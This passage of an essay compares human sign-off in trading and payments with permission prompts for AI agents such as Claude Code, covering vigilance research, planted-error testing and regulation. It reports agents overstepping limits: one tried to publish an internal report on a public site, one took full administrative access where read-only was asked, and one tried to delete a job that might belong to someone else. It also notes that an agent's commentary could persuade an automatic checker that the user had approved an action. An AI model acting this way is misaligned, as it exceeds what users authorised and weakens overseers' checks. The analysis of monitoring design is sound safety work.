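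Automatic limits can also stop working without anyone noticing. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off some checks in its order router because CitiSmart already performed them, and a software bug also disabled the router's control against duplicate orders. That May, the router began sending an exchange about 600 orders a second for one client. The exchange noticed at 14:27. Citigroup's IT support team asked the Electronic Execution desk for approval to cancel the orders and finished cancelling them at 14:45, by which time the router had sent 1,066,493. At 600 a second, it sent about 650,000 of those after the exchange had noticed.

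The approval took an unknown share of those 18 minutes. But waiting for approval is much riskier when someone is trying to stop a faulty program, because the program keeps running in the meantime. A firm can reasonably require two people to release an order and only one to cancel it.

### The $81 trillion credit

In a striking recent case from finance, a person caught an error in a payment rather than a trade. In April 2024, Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, Financial Times). A sanctions filter had stopped four payments to an escrow account in Brazil. The bank quickly cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. Technology staff told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, and the employee failed to delete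 the 15 zeros already in the amount field.

A second official assigned to check the transaction also missed the error, and the bank processed the transaction the next morning. Ninety minutes later, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and found the credit. Citigroup reversed it several hours after that, and no money left the bank.

The sum was more than 1.5 times the value of all the companies in the S&P 500 (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). Anyone who read the amount would have known it was wrong, so the official probably approved it without reading it, unless the screen displayed it badly. Citigroup told Fortune that its "detective controls" had found the error, that a payment of this size could not have been executed, and that other controls would have stopped the money from leaving. The third employee may have been working from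 an automatic report on the balances, in which case the software also helped catch the error.

The third employee, who was not approving the payment, found the error in figures that should have agreed with each other. In three other cases, someone also caught the problem after approval by consulting a source other than the one the approval had relied on. The Citigroup trader found the 2022 error on a screen showing the desk's exposure, and a Mizuho employee spotted the J-Com order on the exchange's own terminal. At Société Générale, a phone call to the supposed counterparty exposed Kerviel.

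This pattern may partly reflect which catches become public, since newspapers have little to report when a reviewer refuses a bad order in time. Even large near misses are mostly hidden. An internal Citigroup report counted ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024, down from 13 the year before. Banks do not have to report near misses to regulators, so these figures are hard to compare with those of other banks.

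### What a reviewer needs

These catches suggest that a reviewer needs information from a source other than the person or program that produced the order. The second Morgan Stanley supervisor had only the first supervisor's word, which was based on what Miller had told the account representative. Showing Rochdale's capital on the approval screen would have been more useful than showing the new limit and a generic reason.

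A reviewer also needs a list short enough to read, but how the firm shortens it matters. In 2018, Citigroup's monitoring screen did not rank alerts by value or urgency, and staff dealt with them one after another. After the loss, the bank decided to rank them by value and by whether they needed attention before an auction. Ranking puts the most important alerts first and keeps the others available. Filtering is riskier. In 2022, software used by one Citigroup team hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts.

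A reviewer with written criteria knows what would justify a refusal. Morgan Stanley had no written criteria for raising a threshold, and a supervisor there thought the threshold was meant to catch typing errors. Staff at the Tokyo exchange had a rule for querying unusually large orders, and one of them called Mizuho within two minutes.

Reviewers need enough time to finish reading, which Centeno did not have at Canaccord. Without it, the other conditions hardly matter, but reviewers who are given more time may not use it.

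The reviewer must also be able to refuse. ESMA says that independent monitors of algorithmic trading should not report to the trader and should have the power to challenge them. It does not consider the head of a trading desk independent of the desk's traders, and it does not consider an IT department powerful enough to challenge them. By this standard, the team that normally watched Citigroup's alerts could not have counted as independent monitors, because it belonged to the technology division. Morgan Stanley's supervisors probably would not have qualified either, because they sat on the desk whose customers they were judging.

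The condition that refusing should not harm the reviewer has the weakest direct evidence. The incentive formula implies that even a small personal penalty for delaying sound orders can discourage careful reading. But none of the published cases records what happened to the bonus or career of a reviewer who refused an order. A firm could look for such harm itself by comparing the appraisals of reviewers who refuse often with those of reviewers who rarely do.

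### Remedies that researchers have tried

Most tests of ways to keep reviewers attentive are experiments in which people search for rare targets, such as a letter T among Ls. Several sensible remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues list most of them, and *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* adds the results of letting searchers correct an answer.

| Remedy | Result when targets were rare |
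|---|---|
| Making people wait before answering | Did not eliminate the extra misses |
| Showing people which areas they had not looked at | Searches were no more thorough |
| Showing half the items at a time | Did not reduce the effect of rarity |
| Filming people as they searched | Improved detection overall, but rarity did as much harm as before |
| Letting people correct their last answer | Reduced misses in easy searches, but barely helped in hard ones |

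Delays do help with one kind of mistake. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) reports that people in easy searches sometimes press the usual key out of habit, and that a forced delay can prevent this. Citigroup's final confirmation resembles an easy search because it showed a single total, so a pause there might have helped. A pause before the list of 711 warnings would probably have helped less.

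Chen and Howe also made participants confirm each answer and let them change it. In their first experiment, participants changed about 2.8% of their answers. They were in a laboratory with nothing else to do, so confirmation boxes may prompt few changes on a busy trading desk.

#### A second reviewer who cannot see the first decision

Hiding the first decision should prevent the second reviewer from copying it. At Breast Screen Victoria, an Australian screening service, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third decides if they disagree. But experiments on double reading conflict. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that Kunar and colleagues found fewer misses when people worked in pairs on a laboratory mammogram task. Wolfe and colleagues found that two searchers together missed about as many targets as the better of the two did alone, because they tended to miss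 the same ones.

If people reviewing orders also tend to miss the same ones, a firm with two reviewers pays for the review twice and gains little.

Giving the reviewers different tasks may work better. Menneer and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare targets when each searched for a different type than when one person searched for all of them. One reviewer could compare the order with the customer's instructions while the other checked whether the customer could afford it. The two would be less likely to miss the same errors, although nobody appears to have tested this arrangement on a trading desk.

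#### Planted errors

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. Their threat image projection systems add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, and notify the screener afterwards that it was a test. Many countries require such systems. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training.

Planted targets can improve detection as well as measure it. In one experiment, Becker and colleagues had 102 students search 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. In another part of the session, the researchers added 50 extra displays and gave feedback on each. For about half the students, the extra displays always contained a T and were scattered among the real ones. The other students saw them in a single block, half of which contained a T. Both groups found more of the real targets with the extra displays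 than without them, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. They also took about 8% longer to decide that a display contained no target.

But the planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In a second experiment, students looked for both Ts and Os, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often the researchers had planted it. A trading firm that planted only orders with an extra zero might train its staff to find extra zeros but do little to help them notice an order for the wrong company's shares, which was Daiwa's mistake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, note that some of the images projected in airport screening look unrealistic, which could make the systems less effective.

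Chen and Howe hoped planted targets would outperform double reading. They had one person read each image and used the time saved to show that person extra images that always contained a target, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. In their second experiment, which used shapes resembling tumours, people found more real targets but also raised more false alarms. They distinguished targets from non-targets about as well as with double reading, and Chen and Howe could not recommend a clinical trial. The experiments were small, with 13 people reading under both systems in each.

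For a trading desk, more false alarms would mean more sound orders held up. The number of fake orders needed is also a problem. For the students who got scattered displays with a T, these were a quarter of all displays. Matching that share for a reviewer with 400 orders a day would take about 133 fake faulty orders daily. Adding four a day would be manageable and would make 1% of the queue faulty, but the experiments do not show whether so few would keep anyone alert. The desk could still use them to measure how many errors the reviewer catches.

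Another way to make faults seem common is to tell reviewers falsely that they have missed some. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets when there had been none, and people then found more of the real ones. A firm that tried this would probably lose its reviewers' trust as soon as they checked an order they had supposedly got wrong.

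#### Forced reasons and a different question

Trials offer little support for requiring a written reason for each approval, and the trading cases suggest that whether it helps depends on the reason given. At Morgan Stanley, "trading style" could be given as the reason for any request. Citigroup required the owner of each trading limit to justify it every year, but the 2021 review failed to catch incorrect documentation for one limit. A second team was supposed to challenge the justifications, but an outside review later found that there was not always evidence that it had.

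A stated reason for approval is a better control when somebody can check it. After the SEC examined Goldman's short-selling desk, the bank made staff name a specific source for the shares they promised. Naming a lender takes more work than choosing a category, and a colleague can call the lender to confirm.

Changing the question may help more than asking for a reason. Taylor and colleagues asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether a target was present. According to Becker and colleagues, this eliminated the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare, but it also made people choose an item in every display, even when there was no target. When other researchers then asked whether the chosen item really was a target, the tendency returned.

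A trading firm could have the reviewer pick the strangest order in each batch and always call the person who placed it, so the reviewer would not have to decide whether to call. A batch of 50 orders would require one call. The calls would interrupt many traders unnecessarily, but the reviewer could not finish the task by just clicking "approve".

### What supervisors have found recently

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate automatic checks on orders before they reached the market. The weaknesses were mostly in the people and procedures around those checks. Some firms had not clearly recorded who was responsible for the checks, and some compliance staff knew too little about algorithmic trading to challenge the traders effectively. At some firms, a few employees had to investigate a large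 volume of alerts about possible market abuse.

The FCA later disclosed in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) that it had used attestations with two of the firms to make sure they made progress. An attestation is itself a signed assurance, so its value depends on the work done before signing. The review relied on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, a data request and meetings. It is therefore better evidence about procedures than about whether staff read what they approve.

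The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted ESMA and national regulators to carry out a similar exercise across the EU in 2024. They found that most firms had built in pre-trade checks, but that practices differed and were "not always robust". In its 2026 briefing, ESMA recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading as well as the trader. It also expects firms to apply limits to the parent order as well as to the child orders, since a huge order can consist of thousands of ordinary ones. For firms that do not use algorithms, it suggests warnings about out-of-date data feeds. A similar warning in PTE could have alerted the Citigroup trader to the missing index price before they relied on the total.

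The FCA also found that some firms review a random sample of closed market abuse alerts a second time. This is good practice, but it usually misses rare errors. If one approval in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of containing no wrong approvals.

### Auditing a firm's own sign-off

A firm can learn more by combining its logs with planted errors. The logs need to record when each held order appeared on the reviewer's screen, what the reviewer decided and when, and what happened to the order afterwards.

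In a hypothetical firm, three reviewers each handle 2,000 real orders in a quarter. The firm adds 20 faulty orders to each reviewer's queue and excludes them from the refusal rate and the median time.

| Reviewer | Real orders refused | Refusal rate | Median seconds | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1% | 6 | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| B | 3 | 0.15% | 45 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
| C | 160 | 8% | 30 | 15 of 20 (75%) |

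Approver A catches most of the planted errors, despite looking the most careless when judged only by speed and refusals. This may be because A knows the customers well and needs only a few seconds to spot an odd order. Approver B takes more than seven times as long and catches very few errors, perhaps because orders wait on the screen while B does something else.

C catches about as many errors as A but refuses 80 times as many real orders. If one real order in 1,000 is faulty, C's queue contained about two bad orders, so at least 158 of C's 160 refusals were probably mistakes. The firm should find out what C is looking for before it treats these refusals as good caution.

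Twenty planted errors give only a rough estimate of a reviewer's catch rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 85% for A and from about 5% to 36% for B. The firm can be fairly confident that A is better than B, but it can't rank A against C. It should also compare review times within each reviewer's log. A reviewer who spends six seconds on both a routine order and one a hundred times larger may not be reading either.

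The firm can learn still more by counting each type of planted error separately. Suppose A caught all ten orders with an extra zero but only four of the ten for the wrong company's shares. A clearly reads the orders, so a reminder to pay attention probably wouldn't help. More likely, the approval screen doesn't show the customer's original instruction, and the firm should add it.

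## Do these cases carry over to AI agents that ask for permission?

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that plans a task and carries it out in steps, such as running commands or placing an order. Many agents stop before certain steps and ask a person for permission. In the best-known trading cases, staff mostly overrode a machine's refusal, so the popular idea of staff approving whatever the algorithm proposed fits these agents better than it fits those cases.

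The evidence on AI agents is also better in one respect, because the AI company Anthropic has used planted errors to test people using Claude Code, its programming agent. No trading firm is known to have tested its reviewers this way.

### What agents ask people to approve

Claude Code originally asked the user for approval before running a command or modifying a file. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for individual and team subscriptions. In this mode, a second AI model checks risky actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The agent then looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

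The American broker Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own AI agents in May 2026. Robinhood (2026) announced that each agent trades from a separate account and can use only the money the customer puts there. The product page, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, advertises a default review of each trade. But a customer can tell the agent to stop asking, and Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that the agent can then trade without confirmation. The customer bears any loss either way, because Robinhood's terms make customers responsible for every order their agents place.

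Robinhood's agents can also simulate an order and receive any warnings about it before placing it. The kind of warning that the Citigroup trader dismissed may therefore reach software before it reaches a person.

Customers of Public, a rival broker, describe a strategy in ordinary language and approve the agent once, before it starts, according to *Public.com launches AI investing agents*. They are in a similar position to Indian investors who had tested a trading rule and saw little point in clicking on every order it produced.

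For purchases, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* is a technical standard with two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the finished purchase and signs for it. In the autonomous mode, the user signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs for a purchase that fits them. The merchant and the payment provider must check the purchase against those limits with ordinary code, not a language model. The consent screen must also run without a language model, so the agent cannot change what the user sees.

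| Service | What the person approves | What else limits the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, manual prompts | Each command or file change that the user's settings don't already allow | The user's own rules |
| Claude Code, auto mode | Only what the agent or the tool refers back to the user | An automatic check of risky actions |
| Robinhood, trades | Each trade, unless the customer chooses otherwise | The money in the separate account |
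| Robinhood, credit card | Each purchase, if the customer opts in | A spending limit |
| Public | The agent, once | The customer's instructions |
| AP2, direct mode | The exact purchase and payment | Checks by merchant and payment provider |
| AP2, autonomous mode | Limits on future purchases | The same checks, against those limits |

### How often people approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. An earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93% and said that constant clicking leads people to stop paying close attention. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, though. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants something different, but it suggests that people read plans.

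A 3% refusal rate is higher than the rate at Morgan Stanley, whose staff released all 20 held orders, but it doesn't show whether users were catching dangerous commands. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers, who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

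Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the comparison follows from that:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which were the ones that most needed a second reviewer. Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 89.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

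The same figures help explain the 3% refusal rate. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous and users caught 13.6% of those, only about one refusal in 220 would stop a dangerous command. The rest would be refusals of harmless commands, perhaps because the user preferred another approach.

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this test. The testers also had little reason to read carefully, since they were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database is at risk may read more closely. But the testers knew somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

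Evidence from real use points the same way but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved by hand may have been doing riskier work.

### What happens with experience

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so the comparison is between different people. This result is still better evidence of declining attention than anything from trading.

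Over months of use, many people stop approving individual actions. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% by the 750th session, according to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*. The figures come from an Anthropic study of its users, reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Anthropic interprets the rise as users gradually coming to trust Claude Code, but adds that some may be changing a default they never liked.

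Trust might be justified if experienced users watched the agent's work more closely and stepped in when necessary. The Decoder reports that they gave it more freedom but did not intervene much more often. They may have stopped watching, or they may have learned which tasks the agent could handle. The study measured what users did, so it cannot show which explanation is right.

By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off its permission prompts or told it not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. India's retail investors had also found ways to avoid the click required of them. A permission prompt may therefore protect nobody if users find it tiresome, and a tool's designers need to count the people who have switched it off as well as those who click "approve".

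### What agents have in common with trading systems

The volume of requests creates the same difficulty as at Goldman's short-selling desk, though on a smaller scale. Anthropic says the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. It also says users spend an average of 20 hours a week in Claude Code, or four hours a day over a five-day week. At 30 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take 100 minutes, more than 40% of those four hours.

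Dangerous actions also seem to be rare, although their frequency in ordinary use is unclear. To test auto mode, Anthropic collected only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In each case, an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later. A developer could approve prompts for weeks without seeing a dangerous action, and rare faults are easy to miss.

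Time pressure takes a different form with coding agents. A trader who waits may lose a good price or get a customer complaint. A coding agent sits idle until its user answers, but the user is often busy with other work and wants the task finished. Among Anthropic's business customers, people using auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). Keen users may have been more productive anyway, so permission prompts probably account for only part of the difference.

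Approvals given to AI agents may be better documented than approvals in trading. AP2 keeps signed copies of the purchase terms, which its specification treats as evidence of what the user saw, whereas Morgan Stanley's supervisors recorded only a generic reason. But a signature proves only that the screen displayed the terms, and in a dispute it could count against a buyer who signed without reading them.

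### Where a numeric limit doesn't help

Most trading controls depend on numbers, such as an order's value or its share of daily volume, and this kind of control suits some AI agents well. A Robinhood customer who puts $500 in an agent's account knows roughly the most the agent can lose, since at launch it could only buy shares and sell those it held. That limit is a firmer guarantee than the customer could get by reading the agent's requests carefully.

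It is much harder to put a number on what a coding agent might do. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing data but chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode stopped both actions, but a size limit would have stopped neither, because one short command can publish a file or hand over an account.

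Some agent errors resemble Daiwa's order for the wrong company. A user at Anthropic told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, even though that job could have belonged to someone else. To catch the error, the user would have had to check the name against the job they meant.

The alternative to a numeric limit is to restrict what an agent can reach. A sandbox lets the agent work without access to the outside network or the user's other files. This is closer to a hard block than to a warning, but the user must configure each new capability, and tasks that need outside access will not work. Separate credentials for each task would also have made the billing error harmless, provided the agent could not use them to grant itself more access.

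### Agents that can explain themselves

The software at Goldman that sent thousands of $1 orders gave no reasons for them. An agent can describe what it is doing and why, and answer questions, which should help a reviewer. But persuasive explanations also helped Miller at Rochdale and Kerviel at Société Générale.

Anthropic's automatic checker sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's commentary or the material the agent has read. Anthropic withheld these because the agent might otherwise convince the checker that the user had implicitly approved an action. When Anthropic's engineers included them in a test, the checker became worse at catching actions that went too far.

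People using Claude Code usually see its explanation along with the command. A tool could instead show them the command next to their original request and offer the explanation afterwards. They could then compare the two, much as the Citigroup trader could compare the exposure on the screen with the one they had expected. The test involved software, though, so people might respond differently.

An explanation is most useful when the reviewer can check it independently. If an agent says that a folder contains only temporary files, the user can open the folder. Asking the agent whether it is sure would only produce another statement from the agent, much as sending Kerviel another email would only have produced another explanation from him.

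### When the agent knows more than its reviewer

A human reviewer can make the outcome worse by refusing good actions, as some participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* did when they rejected correct advice. As agents improve, they will probably be right in a growing share of disagreements, and a reviewer who cannot follow an agent's reasoning will struggle to recognise when it is wrong.

But an agent can be a better programmer than its user and still misunderstand what the user wants. Auto mode's failures show this. It let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, one user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request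 but had not mentioned overwriting earlier work.

Goldman's Mission Control employee made a similar mistake when he took his colleagues' silence as permission. The user knows what they intended, which neither the agent nor the checker can learn by studying the command more carefully. At Citigroup, too, only the trader knew the intended size of the order. A person is therefore more useful for answering "Did you mean all of these files?" than for judging whether a command is technically safe.

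### What regulators ask for

In the United States, FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) listed agents "acting autonomously without human validation and approval" among the risks for brokerage firms. It suggested that firms consider where to put a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them, but it did not recommend human approval of every action.

Early in 2026, Greg Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, described in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* the agents that its member firms were beginning to explore. Some generate trading strategies and execute the trades, with "varying levels of human oversight". Others monitor trades for signs of manipulation, which was Centeno's job at Canaccord.

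FINRA's latest oversight report, published on December 7, 2026, suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems and keeping them out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. It also recommends detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

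These are suggested practices, and they are hard to reconcile with a market in which Robinhood and Public already let customers' agents trade. They do avoid the main weakness of sign-off, because an agent without access to the trading system cannot do harm there even if a tired employee clicks "approve". Clear shutdown authority would also have helped Knight, whose staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the faulty router.

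Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

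Reviewers in the trading cases lacked much of this. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, and making a trader aware of automation bias would not have corrected the false total on the Citigroup screen. Warning people about overreliance only partly worked in Skitka's experiment.

Article 14 does require sign-off for one use, remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as law enforcement and border control. Separate confirmation matters because a second reviewer can rely on the first, as the second of two supervisors did at Morgan Stanley.

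The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, but not securities trading or coding assistants as such, so Article 14 would not cover most of the agents described here. Article 14 has also not yet taken effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

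### Approving every action or setting limits

In 2026, Anthropic holds that an automatic check should replace routine permission prompts. Some of its customers already work this way. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers review the finished changes. The payments industry is moving in a similar direction. Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, which is best known for login standards, describes a shift from purchases that a person triggers to continuous processes governed by policies. He wants signed records of what the user authorised, so that others can verify whether the agent stayed within those limits.

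The argument for this view is that people approve almost everything anyway and could spend that time on decisions they actually read. But it depends on someone setting the limits well. A customer who signs a vague spending policy carelessly approves many purchases at once. Staff can also raise a limit that looks firm, as Morgan Stanley's did twice in one afternoon with its $200 million limit.

Others want people to keep making the decisions when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo. EU lawmakers took this view of biometric identification. Anthropic partly agrees, since it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems a business depends on) themselves. In March it conceded that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully examines every action.

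A rough calculation shows why both sides may be right about different actions. Suppose again that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a user spends five seconds on each prompt and loses a minute over each of 30 needless refusals. A thousand prompts then cost about 113 minutes. If users catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, the time spent for each one caught is

113 ÷ 0.136 ≈ 830 minutes

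or about 14 hours. Manual approval is then worthwhile if a dangerous command would cost more than 14 hours to put right, and there is no better safeguard.

If auto mode checks the commands as well, the person adds much less. The testers caught only six of the 1,053 commands that auto mode would have allowed, or about 0.57%. The time spent for each additional command caught is

113 ÷ 0.0057 ≈ 19,800 minutes

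or about 330 hours, more than eight working weeks. Approving every prompt would be a poor use of time for most programming, where users can restore an earlier version of a file. It might be justified for deleting a company's only copy of its customer data.

These calculations rest on the assumption that people would read a rare request to delete that data as carelessly as the hundredth routine prompt of the day. They might read it much more carefully, given how often users reject plans. But if these rare requests were nearly always sound, people could also learn to approve them by habit. A firm could test this by planting a few harmless imitations among the requests its own staff review in their ordinary work, much as Anthropic did with its testers.
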